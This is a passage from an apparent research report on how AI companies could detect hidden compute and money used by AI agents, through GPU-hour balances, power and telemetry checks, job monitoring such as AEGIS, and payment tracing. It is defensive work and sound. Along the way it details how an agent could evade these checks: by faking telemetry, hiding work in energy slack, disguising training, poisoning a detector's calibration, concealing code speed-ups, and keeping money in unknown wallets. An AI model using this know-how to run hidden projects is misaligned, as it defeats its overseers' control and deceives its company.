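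| | Auditors catch some quietly | Auditors catch no others |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed publicly through an auditor | 1 | 1 |
| Exposed publicly in another way | 4 | 4 |
| Caught quietly by auditors | 30 | 0 |
| Never found | 65 | 95 |
| True rate at which auditors detect programmes | 31% | 1% |

A historian would see the same five public cases in both versions and report that accounts gave the first clue in one of the five. The table of real cases could therefore make auditors look much worse or much better than they are.

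How programmes become public also distorts the sample. A programme that flies weapons over a hostile army is far more likely to be exposed by a crash than one that pays consultants. Large programmes employ more people who might talk, and failures attract more attention than successes. Two of the five cases, the Manhattan Project and Chevaline, became public when governments announced them, so the table could be missing similar programmes that no government chose to announce.

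South Africa shows how much can stay hidden even after a scandal. By the end of November 1978, officials had reviewed 125 of the 138 projects. They ended 57 and continued 68, of which 56 remained secret. Members of Parliament learned how many projects there were but not what the projects did.

Records can also disappear before anyone outside has read them. When the TRC asked for a report on the audits of secret funds between 1960 and 1994, the Auditor-General had already returned the audit papers to the departments concerned. Several departments had since disposed of theirs under approved procedures, and he could not give an opinion on the accounts.

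Measuring a detection rate requires knowing how many projects were hidden. Governments are unlikely to plant fake secret programmes in their own budgets to see whether legislators notice. An AI company could run such a test fairly cheaply by planting unapproved computing jobs, as long as the people checking the records did not know which jobs were planted.

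## How could compute be counted and matched to approved work?

To find a planted job, or a real one that an agent has hidden, a company must first know how many GPU-hours it had and where they went. A shop that starts the week with 100 boxes, sells 80 and has 17 left can tell that three are missing before it suspects anyone. A data centre can account for chip time in the same way. Unused hours can't be stored for later, so every chip-hour, used or unused, must be assigned to a category in the month it passed.

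### The compute balance

Suppose a company runs 10,000 GPUs for 30 days. It has 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million GPU-hours available. The company's staff subtract downtime, when chips were broken or off for maintenance, and idle time, when working chips had no job and measurements confirm that they were doing nothing. Then they match every remaining GPU-hour to a job, and every job to an authorisation.

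unexplained = available − downtime − idle − approved jobs

| | GPU-hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 7,200,000 | 100% |
| Approved jobs | 6,120,000 | 85% |
| Idle | 720,000 | 10% |
| Downtime | 288,000 | 4% |
| Unexplained | 72,000 | 1% |

All these figures are invented. The residual of 72,000 GPU-hours is what 100 GPUs would provide if they ran all month without a break.

Before deciding whether 1% is a lot, the staff can sort these hours by which record is missing. Suppose 40,000 went to scheduler jobs that nobody had approved. The staff can ask whoever submitted those jobs, and will often find a project whose approval ran out halfway through the month. Another 20,000 come from chips that drew working power while the scheduler had no job on them, so someone started programs without going through the scheduler. The last 12,000 have no measurements because the monitoring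 software had crashed. The crash may be harmless, but an agent that switched off the monitoring would leave the same gap, so investigators should look into the crash as well as the hours.

The balance works only if the staff measure idle time. If they count a chip as idle whenever it has no scheduled job, the 20,000 GPU-hours of work outside the scheduler will be recorded as idle time and disappear from the residual. Downtime can hide work in the same way, because a chip on the repair list may be running normally. The list of chips should come from purchase records and a walk through the building. If it comes from the scheduler, a rack that nobody connected to the scheduler will be missing from both sides of the sum.

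Jobs can also include idle time, because chips that a team reserves but doesn't use still count as approved, much like the NRO's unspent money. A company could report both reserved and busy hours for every job, so that someone can add up the idle hours.

### What each record can and cannot show

| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | Who asked for which chips, when and for how long | What the program did, or any work started outside the scheduler |
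| Chip telemetry | How busy each chip was, second by second | What the work was for, or whether someone has faked the readings |
| Power meter | When the chips were working | How much they calculated |
| Network traffic | Where data went, and how much | Work whose results stay on the same machines |
| Cloud invoice | Which machines the company rented, and for how long | Whether they were busy, or what anyone rented through another account |

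A scheduler is the program that queues jobs and assigns chips to them. Its log is the best record of what people asked for, and it links each job to an account. The cloud invoice gives the provider's count of rented machines, so it can confirm part of the top line of the balance. But a rented machine usually costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so the invoice can't help check the lines below.

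*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine telemetry readings that every recent Nvidia GPU provides without slowing down. They cover how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds and the data going in and out. None of them reveals a customer's data or model. However, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that software under the operator's control collects the readings. A dishonest operator could make them up, or replay readings from a permitted job while a hidden one runs. An agent with administrator rights might be able to do the same.

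A power meter outside the machine avoids this problem and is good at catching work on a chip that should be idle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that an idle A100 GPU drew between 63 and 96 watts (*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, 2026). A fully loaded one draws about 370 watts (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026).

It is much harder to work out from electricity how much calculation a busy chip did. In the A100 tests, the energy for one arithmetic operation ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format. Even within one 16-bit format it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19, largely because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others. A cheat can exploit this range:

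hidden operations = (energy the checker must allow for − energy the declared work used) ÷ energy per hidden operation

An operator could run the declared work on numbers that take only 1.10 picojoules per operation to process. The checker can't rule out that each operation used 2.19 picojoules, which leaves 1.09 picojoules per operation for hidden work. Hidden operations in an 8-bit format can take as little as 0.51 picojoules each, so every declared operation leaves enough energy for two hidden ones. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power leaves room for some more hidden work.

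In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity in its declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because 8-bit operations run up to twice as fast as operations in that format. It is somewhat pessimistic, because the hidden operations that use the least energy multiply zeros and so compute nothing. When Kimpson and colleagues measured a layer of a real language model, each operation used about five times as much energy. But they also built a schedule that hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity while using the same energy as an honest run.

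If the checker can re-run the declared work and measure its energy, the worst case falls to 34%. With further assumptions about what the hidden work is, it falls to about 6%. But re-running helps very little unless the checker also knows how fast the operator's chip was running, and nobody yet has a practical way to measure that independently.

Network records are most useful when hidden work has to communicate, as ROME's mining did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would capture traffic on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The device would make it harder to get the results of hidden work out, though it would not directly prevent the work itself.

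### The three-way match

An accounts department pays a supplier after checking that the order, delivery note and invoice agree. For compute, the equivalents are the approval, the job record and an independent meter. The table shows what a checker might find for a hypothetical job approved for 500 GPU-hours. The meter column counts hours in which the job's chips drew working power.

| Approval | Job record | Meter | What probably happened |
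|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 480 | 475 | The job ran within its allowance |
| 500 | 480 | 290 | The job reserved chips and left many of them idle |
| 500 | 480 | 560 | The chips kept working after the job had officially ended |
| None | 480 | 475 | Someone ran a job without approval |
| None | None | 475 | Someone bypassed the scheduler |

A company would find the unapproved job by comparing approvals with job records. It would find the chips that kept working and the work outside the scheduler by comparing job records with the meter. If it made only one of these comparisons, it would miss what the other reveals.

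The match also has to cover each job and each chip separately. In the second row, the job reserved 190 GPU-hours that it didn't use. If somebody else used 190 GPU-hours outside the scheduler, the job records and the meter would still agree on the month's total. Anyone who can edit all the records can make them agree, so the match depends on keeping them under separate control.

An approval can cover much more than a number of compute hours. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) built AEGIS, a system for shared research computers. They were worried about outsiders hijacking an agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a data file the agent reads. The agent then does the attacker's work under its user's valid login, so it passes every access check.

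AEGIS gives each agent a profile, based on what its task requires, that lists the files it may read, the internet addresses it may contact, the tools it may run, and limits on running time and memory. AEGIS ties the profile to the job's number in Slurm, a widely used scheduler, so that an attacker can't swap in a more permissive one. Once a second, software on each machine reports which files the agent opened, which connections it made and which programs it started. A central program compares the report with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job, cut off its access to files, suspend it or kill it.

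Li and colleagues staged four types of attack, three times each, and AEGIS caught every one, typically after half a second. By then the agent had usually sent out about 500 bytes or less. AEGIS raised no false alarms on six ordinary workflows containing 42 actions. Network filters, file audits and a strict sandbox each caught two of the four attack types, and a system that looked for unusual behaviour in one agent at a time caught none.

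These results are good, but the test was small and the same team designed both the attacks and the defence. When the team removed AEGIS's specialised checks one at a time, each removal let exactly one attack through. The profile is also a weak point, because anything it fails to restrict is allowed.

AEGIS monitors files, connections and programs, but not the calculations on a GPU. An agent permitted to run training software on its project's data could probably use that software and data to train a different model without breaking any rule in its profile.

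### Comparing hours with output

If an approved job does something else, the approval, job record and meter can all agree. An output check might still catch it. The checker compares the useful work a job produced with what its GPU-hours should have produced:

expected GPU-hours = verified output ÷ output per GPU-hour in a trial run

Suppose a company approves up to 2,700 GPU-hours to train a model on 40 billion tokens. In a supervised trial on the same type of chip, the training program processes 20 million tokens per GPU-hour, so the job should take 2,000 GPU-hours. It actually takes 2,600. That is within the allowance, but 600 GPU-hours, or 23% of the total, produced nothing the company asked for. Machines may have crashed and repeated their work, the network may have been slow, or the job may have been doing something else.

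This check relies on the fact that hidden work has to fit into the time that declared work leaves free, which Kimpson and colleagues use as the second limit in their calculation. The reasoning does not depend on electricity. If declared work fills 90% of a chip's capacity, hidden work can have at most 10% of the time, although a faster number format might let it do twice as much in that time.

The practical difficulty is knowing a GPU's full capacity. The published peak for an A100 is 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. In the tests it reached only 247 trillion, even on plain matrix multiplication, which is close to the easiest work for a GPU. A checker who used the published figure would therefore find 21% of the capacity missing even if nothing were hidden, so a trial run is a better measure of full capacity.

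Someone other than the agent should conduct the trial. An agent that wrote the training program could make it run slowly during the trial and faster afterwards. It might also find a real improvement that speeds up the job by 20%, leave it out of its report and use the 333 GPU-hours saved for something else. The output check would find nothing wrong, because the job would appear to take the expected 2,000 GPU-hours. This is probably the method's most serious weakness, now that AI writes most of the code at leading labs. A company could ask a separate team, or a different model, to speed up the same program and see how much faster it could run.

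The output also needs checking, because the token count in a job's log comes from the job itself. A checker could start from a saved copy of the partly trained model, rerun a short, randomly chosen stretch of the training, and see whether the result matches the next saved copy.

Some work is also much easier to check than other work. When a company serves a model to customers, it can compare the tokens it generated with the tokens customers received. Research is harder to check because a failed experiment and a hidden project can both use GPU-hours without producing anything the company can use.

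### Recognising mining and training

Researchers have published much more on another approach, trying to infer from measurements what kind of work a machine is doing. Years of practice have come from trying to detect hidden cryptocurrency mining, in which criminals install mining software on other people's cloud servers. One such program, WatchDog, ran undetected for two years.

Flagging programs that use a lot of processor time can miss cryptocurrency miners that limit their own use. *CryptoGuard* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule that flags every program using more than 10% of the processor. The rule caught 74% of the samples from one family of miners and 68% from another.

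Their own system, CryptoGuard, caught 92% and 98% with its better model. It works from system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. CryptoGuard first keeps a rough count of all the calls on a machine to check whether the machine looks suspicious. If it does, CryptoGuard examines the sequence of calls from each program. Miners' attempts to hide can make them easier to recognise at this stage. Some miners keep their processor use low by constantly calling a function that lets other programs run, and ordinary server software calls it much less often.

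Park and colleagues tested CryptoGuard on 123 real mining programs. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of miners it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct, was 96.12% for whole machines and 92.26% for individual programs. It used only 0.06% of the processor's time. For the whole-machine test, however, they trained CryptoGuard on the early part of each five-minute recording and tested it on the last part. The same miners appeared in both parts, so the whole-machine score is weak evidence of how well CryptoGuard detects miners it wasn't trained on. The tests also used ordinary processors, whereas agents such as ROME mine on GPUs.

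There is less research on GPU mining. Tanana (2024), in *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking*, looked for programs that kept a GPU under a high, steady load and filled nearly all its memory. This method caught eight of ten mining set-ups and wrongly flagged one of five legitimate programs, a speed test. The two set-ups it missed varied their load between 60% and 90%. AI training also loads a GPU heavily, and Tanana did not know whether the method would work on a machine that was training and mining at the same time.

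Training differs physically from inference, which is the use of a finished model. Inference needs only a forward pass, in which the model processes its input. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the model and takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass, and then an update that makes the change. Training therefore takes about three times as much calculation per token as inference. Total energy use alone can't distinguish the two, because inference on three times as many tokens would use about as much energy. The pattern of power use over time is more informative. For example, the update causes a short dip in power.

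Rahman and Tajdari recorded telemetry from 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU and used it to build a classifier that distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. They then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. The hardest disguises came from an attacker who had studied how the classifier worked. The classifier detected 43% to 87% of these when it had not been trained on that particular trick. It also raised false alarms about 3% of the time, so if 10,000 chips were running only ordinary inference, it would wrongly flag about 300 of them as training at any given moment.

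Gargiulo and Kulp replaced the telemetry with a probe clamped around one GPU's power cables. Using five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on AI models absent from its training data. Operators disguised training best by updating only a small add-on to the model and scattering the updates among long stretches of inference. The classifier detected this 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised the detection rate to at least 98%.

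Disguising training also uses compute. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. At those rates, a project that needed 20,000 GPU-hours in the open would need roughly 28,000 to 65,000 in disguise, and the agent would have to take those hours from some entry in the balance. It may need less extra compute in practice if it hides its updates among inference that the company wanted anyway, because it then doesn't have to run additional inference as cover.

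A single meter for a whole data centre would be simpler than a probe on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and then pause together to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use has a rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues wrote a program that tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data at two readings a second, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise they found evaded detection for a whole day in 13% of runs, but in a small experiment, training a model equally well with this disguise took 93% more compute.

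This would help an inspector find a huge secret training run, but it wouldn't help much with detecting an agent. In the simulations, the target run accounted for 90% of the data centre's peak AI power. The simulations treated several smaller training runs as innocent background activity, and an agent using 1% of the chips would be part of that background. Ordinary equipment with a regular cycle can also cause false alarms.

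### Is it the work that somebody approved?

An AI company trains models all the time, so it learns little from an alarm that a chip is training. It needs to know whether the chip is doing the approved work. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggested recording measurements of permitted work and later investigating anything that looks different, which avoids having to predict how someone might cheat.

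Kimpson (2026) tried this on one H200 GPU in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The GPU was permitted to read prompts, generate answers and sit idle. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, amid answer generation. The check detected all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

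That false-alarm rate was measured mostly while the chip was idle. The chip was busy for only about half an hour of the 8.8 hours, so the data can't rule out as many as six false alarms an hour on a working chip. The alarm also went off almost continuously when the chip ran undeclared programs that had nothing to do with AI. This is the right result for accounting, since those programs weren't approved either.

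A cheat could tamper with the recordings used to set the check's alarm level. The check sets this level so that about 5% of one batch of permitted recordings would exceed it. When Kimpson slipped 18 five-second pieces of training into a batch of 340 recordings, the level rose so far that the check completely missed the best-hidden training run. The damaged check raised no extra false alarms and still caught obvious training, so to find the problem, a company would have to test the check with training that it had hidden itself.

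Another of Kimpson's results is more worrying for an AI company. When full training of a model made up 7% of the recordings that defined permitted work, the check no longer flagged a separate run of the same kind. Kimpson treats the inclusion of training in those recordings as sabotage, but a company that honestly listed training among its permitted work would presumably get the same result. So although the check can tell training from inference, it probably can't tell the approved training run from a similar run on a different model.

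Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the signatures of training and inference may become harder to separate as the two kinds of work grow more alike. Training still has to keep changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Scher and Thiergart thought that a system to monitor such changes in a chip's memory might be feasible within three years. But it would also detect changes made by approved training.

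Office computers present a similar problem. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tried to find AI agents that employees run without telling the IT department. An agent typically connects to a remote service and runs commands, but so does an ordinary software installer. They argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a non-AI service, and that nobody can tell the two apart by looking only at programs and connections.

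They tested this on one workstation with 12 simple agents, three other AI components and nine ordinary workloads, running everything five times. Two rules based on behaviour alone flagged every twin as an agent. Their program, Agent Detector, also identifies which company's service is at the other end of the connection, using a list of 184 entries for AI services. It flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of the runs. It detected an agent that worked on and off in only about a third of scans, and it missed very short-lived agents. With so few programs the percentages don't mean much, but the argument about twins doesn't depend on them.

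For a training job, the equivalent of the service's identity would be the code, the data and the starting model. An approval could list all three, and a checker could confirm that the job had loaded exactly those. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a demanding version of this. Taps on the network inside a cluster would log random samples of what goes into and out of the chips, including the small programs, called kernels, that the chips run. The checker would re-run some of these samples and compare everything in the log with the declared code. The taps would probably sit between servers, because tapping a single chip's connections would be very difficult. The checker might also be able to fill most of the cluster's memory with random data and confirm that the data was still there, which would leave little room for a second model.

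Matching the program that ran to the approved one would catch an agent that swapped in a different program. But if the agent wrote the approved program itself, a perfect match proves only that the code hasn't changed since approval. The agent could have hidden something in it before then.

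## How could an agent's money, accounts and rented servers be traced?

The compute balance covers only chips that a company knows it has. If an agent rents a server from somebody else, the balance doesn't change, and the company would have to find the project by tracing the payment, the account or the server. How hard that is depends largely on how the agent pays.

### How agents pay

Company cards leave fairly good evidence, because the firm that issues the card also enforces its limits. When an agent pays with a restricted card number, the issuer checks the merchant, amount and expiry date before any money moves, as Shengwei You, Joshi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Signed but Unbound*. Prepaid credits leave less evidence, because the top-up shows that somebody approved a sum but the agent can then spend it on anything the supplier sells. API keys leave even less, because anyone who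 has a key can use it and the bill doesn't show who did.

Several companies have written protocols, or shared technical rules, that attach better proof to an agent's purchases. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed documents called mandates. An open mandate states what the user wants and any limits before the agent chooses anything, and a closed mandate records the final purchase. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) explains that closed mandates include a code calculated from the order the merchant signed, so nobody can attach the approval to a different order. The mandate's signature may come from the user or from a key that the agent's provider holds. An auditor would need to know which, because a signature made with the provider's key doesn't show that a person looked at the purchase.

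AP2 also doesn't establish which agent is buying. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* notes that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol does this by adding the agent's signed identity to its web requests.

Both schemes are at an early stage. Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes open standards. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's payments group, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. On 18 November 2026 Visa announced the second phase of its Asia-Pacific programme for agent payments. More than 50 partners in this phase are testing how to recognise trustworthy agents and accept their payments (FinWave Japan's *Visa、「Agentic Ready」第2段階を開始、AIエージェント決済の受け入れ整備を拡大* (2026)). More partners will join during 2027.

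Agents already make payments on a much larger scale through x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. When an agent requests a paid service, the server replies with a price and a payment address. The agent's wallet signs an instruction to pay in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. An intermediary company, known as a facilitator, then submits it to a blockchain, a public record of transactions. The agent needs no account with the seller, no API key and no human approval, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026).

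By mid-2025, Base, the blockchain that carries most of this traffic, had handled about 1,500 x402 payments. A little over a year later, the total had passed 138 million. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* that over 87% of these payments were for less than ten cents. But Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that the number of payments can't be used to measure adoption, because an interested party can easily inflate it. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) counted about $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments on three blockchains, an average of 26 cents, and found that most of the volume did not come from agents. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted total of $15 million. Both dollar totals are tiny compared with ordinary card spending.

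### What a blockchain payment proves

An investigator can read a public blockchain without the agent's help, and the agent can't edit it. The record shows which wallet paid, who received the money, how much and when, but not what the payment was for.

You et al. tested this gap on local copies of the real payment software. A standard x402 payment fixes the recipient, amount and deadline, but not the order. They presented a payment for one order as payment for another at the same price, and the substitution worked in all 300 attempts because each payment carries a unique number that the wallet picks at random, which the merchant can't connect to an order. When they calculated the number from the approved terms instead, the substitution failed every time.

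They also sampled 26,653 real payments on Base. In 98.7% of them, anyone with the signed instruction could have submitted it. The money would still have gone to the right merchant, but the signature alone can't show who triggered the payment.

*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examined AP2, x402 and two other protocols and concluded that the approval, the payment and the service have to stay consistent across everyone involved, so checking each message separately is not enough. The accountant's three-way match is based on the same idea.

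| Payment method | Evidence of approval | What an auditor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Company card | The issuer's limits on merchant, amount and date | The purpose, and proof of what arrived |
| Prepaid credits | The top-up | An itemised record of use |
| API key | None | Who used the key, and for what |
| AP2 | A signed mandate describing the purchase | Which agent acted, and whether a person signed |
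| Visa's protocol | The agent's signed identity | What the user approved |
| x402 | A signature fixing recipient, amount and deadline | Who controls the wallet, and what it bought |

### Limits and alerts

Whatever the payment method, the records are easier to check if each agent has its own identity and budget. If five agents share an API key, the bill may show only a single total, and nobody can tell how much each one spent. An agent's budget should cover its spending across all providers, since with a separate limit at each one it could spend the sum of those limits. The budget should also cover any agents it starts, because otherwise it could get more money by making copies of itself.

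A company can enforce a budget with a hard limit, which blocks further spending, or rely on an alert, which tells somebody about spending that has already happened. The choice can be costly when AI credentials are stolen. In November 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's security business, described such thefts, which they had investigated at banks, retailers, technology companies and transport firms. Fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that charges at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone cut off the thieves' access. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that thieves in one case made more than 500,000 requests to AI models in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second.

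At $100,000 a day, a victim loses about $4,200 an hour. Billing data can lag by a day, as it can on AWS, so an alert based on it might reach the victim only after the full $100,000 had been spent. A hard limit of $1,000 a day, enforced in real time, would have stopped the spending after about 14 minutes.

The limit has to apply to the whole organisation. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* recounts how one group in Google's report used stolen keys to try to create more keys and switch on extra services, and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges. Another thief kept creating and deleting accounts to get around limits on the rate of requests, while watching the victim's billing page to see the damage. A spending limit on each account would have achieved very little, because the thief could always create another. Google recommends spending caps, quotas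 for each model and keys that work only with certain models.

The thieves in these cases were human and had reason to spend quickly, before the victim noticed. An agent that wanted to keep its access might spend slowly and never reach a limit. A hard limit therefore caps the loss but doesn't show that a project exists.

Hard limits also have a drawback. Servers are billed by the hour, so enforcing a limit means shutting them down, which could interrupt customers or ruin work that is almost finished. Many companies accept alerts for this reason. An agent doing internal work rarely needs protection from a shutdown, so a company could give it a hard limit with an alert at half the amount. Prepaid balances and crypto wallets also work as hard limits, unless they are refilled automatically. Grigera Naón cites figures from Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, showing that about 90% of the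 active wallets it assessed received another deposit within 30 days. For most of these wallets, the rule for refilling them probably matters more than the balance.

### Approvals and statements

It is harder to separate the person who approves a purchase from the person or agent who makes it when purchases are tiny. An agent with $50 that pays five cents per search can make 1,000 purchases, and nobody will approve them one at a time. A manager can instead approve the budget and purpose in advance, roughly as in an open AP2 mandate, and someone else can later check a sample of the purchases.

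An agent should still need individual approval for any purchase that gives it something lasting, such as a new supplier account, a server, a domain name or a key, even if the purchase is cheap. A $3 server with an administrator's password could be far more useful to a hidden project than $300 of search results.

Somebody also has to compare the ledger regularly with bank and cloud statements. They should download the statements directly from the bank and the cloud provider, because the agent could alter them if it fetched them itself. A ledger entry with no matching charge is usually a payment that hasn't cleared, but a charge missing from the ledger is more serious, because somebody bought something without recording it.

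Some payment systems provide too little detail for this comparison. The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, lets an agent authorise a spending limit once and then make many tiny payments without a blockchain transaction for each, according to Dune, a blockchain data company. A checker would need the seller's itemised log to see what the agent bought. Visa found that the protocol handled only about $25,000, in roughly 115,000 transactions, in its first few weeks after mid-March 2026.

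### Why free credits need a price

Comparing the ledger with invoices can't reveal theft of free services, because both show zero however much anyone uses. METR discovered this when thieves used credits that a developer had given it for free.

A company can avoid this by recording free credits in its ledger at the price other customers pay. Suppose a developer gives it a billion tokens that normally cost $5 per million. The ledger shows $5,000 coming in. In the first week, the approved tests should use $500 worth, but the provider counts $3,000 worth of use. The company has $2,500 of unexplained use, even though it owes nothing.

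The list price may be more than the credits are worth to the company, but this doesn't affect the check as long as both sides use the same price. The ledger should also show the number of tokens, because if the developer halved its prices, an agent could double its use without changing the dollar figure.

### A register of what the agent holds

Financial records can also miss things that cost very little. Large cloud providers charge roughly $20 a month to store a terabyte of data, which is enough for a copy of many large AI models. Creating another password or API key usually costs nothing. A company can track these in an infrastructure register, which lists every server, storage space, domain name and credential with its owner, purpose and end date.

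The table shows what a search might find on 1 December at an imaginary company.

| Item | Owner | Purpose | End date | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server A | Data team manager | Testing a chatbot | 31 December | In order |
| Server B | Data team manager | Testing a chatbot | 30 September | Still running two months late |
| Storage space | Employee who left in June | Backups | 31 December | No current owner |
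| Domain name | Marketing manager | Blank | 31 March | No recorded purpose |
| API key | None | None | None | Missing from the register |

The checker has to start from the providers' own lists of what exists and look for each item in the register, because starting from the register would never reveal the API key in the last row. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* similarly advises, for hacked accounts, that staff should be able to trace any new server or sudden GPU use to an approved project and user.

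A list of what exists today would still miss the thief who created accounts and soon deleted them. The checker should therefore read the provider's log of everything anyone has created, including items since deleted. The register should also list which services are switched on. In several of Google's cases, the thieves activated AI services the victim had never used, and Google advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation as a critical security incident.

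Crypto wallets need their own entry because an ordinary list of accounts and balances wouldn't include permissions to withdraw money. Some payment methods work by giving another party such a permission, which can outlast the purchase. You et al. found that an unlimited permission still allowed withdrawals 30 days after the approved period had ended.

Most unclaimed items will be harmless things that employees forgot to delete when they left. IT staff sometimes switch off an unclaimed server and wait for someone to complain. That works well for forgotten servers, but if an agent might be using one, investigators should copy its contents and cut off access before switching it off. Resetting a stolen password isn't enough, because servers and scheduled jobs created with it will keep running, according to eSecurity Planet.

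### Money from outside the budget

All these checks start from accounts the company knows about. In the Iran-Contra affair, gifts and profits from missile sales paid for weapons without passing through any government ledger. An agent could likewise earn, receive or steal money that its company never had.

Tax investigators have a way to deal with this. When they suspect that someone has undeclared income and the person's books are unreliable, they can estimate it from what the person owns and spends. This is called the net worth method, and the US Supreme Court approved it in *Holland v. United States* (1954), a case about a married couple convicted of evading income tax for 1948. Net worth means assets minus debts. For an agent, the calculation is:

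unexplained income = growth in net worth + spending − known income

Suppose a company gives a new agent $5,000. A month later the agent has spent $4,900, so it should have $100 left, but investigators find $1,400 in its accounts.

($1,400 − $0) + $4,900 − $5,000 = $1,300

The agent appears to have received $1,300 from somewhere else. Investigators can calculate this amount without knowing its source, which is the method's main advantage over matching payments with invoices.

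But several ordinary mistakes could produce the same $1,300:

| What the investigators missed | Corrected calculation | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The wallet already held $1,300 from an earlier project | ($1,400 − $1,300) + $4,900 − $5,000 | $0 |
| The $4,900 includes $1,300 of cloud services the agent has used but not yet paid for | ($1,400 − $1,300) + $4,900 − $5,000 | $0 |
| The $1,400 includes $500 of unused prepaid credits, already counted as spending | $1,400 + $4,400 − $5,000 | $800 |
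| A supplier gave the agent $200 of free credits, which are still in its account | $1,400 + $4,900 − $5,200 | $1,100 |

The mistake about the earlier project resembles the defence in *Holland*. The couple said the government had overlooked shares and $113,000 in cash that they already owned at the start. If this had been true, they could have been spending old savings instead of new income. The court upheld their convictions but warned that the method could trap innocent people. It required the government to establish the starting net worth with reasonable certainty, follow up the taxpayer's reasonable explanations, and show a likely source for the extra income.

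The starting figure should be easier to establish for an agent than for a couple with cash at home, because a company can record every balance on the day it starts the agent. Checking the agent's explanation may be harder, because an agent that says it received a refund could also write a convincing fake receipt. Investigators would have to confirm the refund with the supplier.

Hidden assets and hidden spending both make the result too low. For example, if the agent also has $2,000 in a wallet that nobody has found, its true unexplained income is $3,300. The result is therefore a minimum, provided investigators have got everything else right.

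### What defeats tracing

An agent will pass the net worth test if it keeps all its outside money in accounts that investigators don't know about. Its known assets don't grow and its known spending stays within budget, so the calculation gives zero unexplained income.

Investigators might be able to trace an agent's hidden money if the agent connects it with its known money. For example, if the agent sends $50 from the company's wallet to a secret one, the transfer appears on the blockchain, and investigators can follow later payments from there. But if it creates a wallet and earns money directly into it, they have no starting point, because the payments are public but nothing in them identifies the agent among millions of other wallets.

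Unusual speed won't help identify an agent's wallet either, because legitimate wallets now start spending just as fast. According to Grigera Naón, the median time between a new wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes less than a year later. An agent could open a wallet, spend everything in it and abandon it between two weekly checks.

Investigators who find an agent's payments can still underestimate how much computing it used if it bought stolen access. Sugue describes a service that sold what it called unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, while passing almost $1 million in costs to one victim. An agent that subscribed might make one $60 payment for thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The model's provider would record the use under the victim's name.

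### What cloud providers could add

Cloud providers could make unknown accounts easier to find by checking who their customers are. US rules already require banks to collect a new customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number, and to verify the customer's identity. If cloud providers did the same, an investigator could ask a provider whether a company or its employees had accounts missing from the register. Providers could also record which agent opened an account, much as Visa's protocol identifies an agent to a shop.

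In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for cloud companies. It would require American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, including those on free trials. The department had not adopted a final rule by the end of 2025. Even if adopted as proposed, the rule would do little to trace most agents at American companies, because a provider could stop checking once it had established that the customer was American.

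Stablecoins have a similar gap. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law that takes effect by January 2027, requires stablecoin issuers to identify their own customers. But someone who receives coins from another wallet may never deal with the issuer. An agent paid in stablecoins for its work could spend them through x402 without anyone having checked its identity.

Wider identity checks would add cost and delay for small customers, and providers would hold more personal data that thieves could steal. Agents could also move to foreign hosts that don't check identity. The checks would still help against an agent that opens an account in its own company's name or with an employee's details, because the provider could notify the company.

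Identity checks would help much less against stolen credentials. The victims in Google's report were genuine customers, so a provider that had checked their identities would still have billed them.

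## How large must a hidden project be before the accounts show it?

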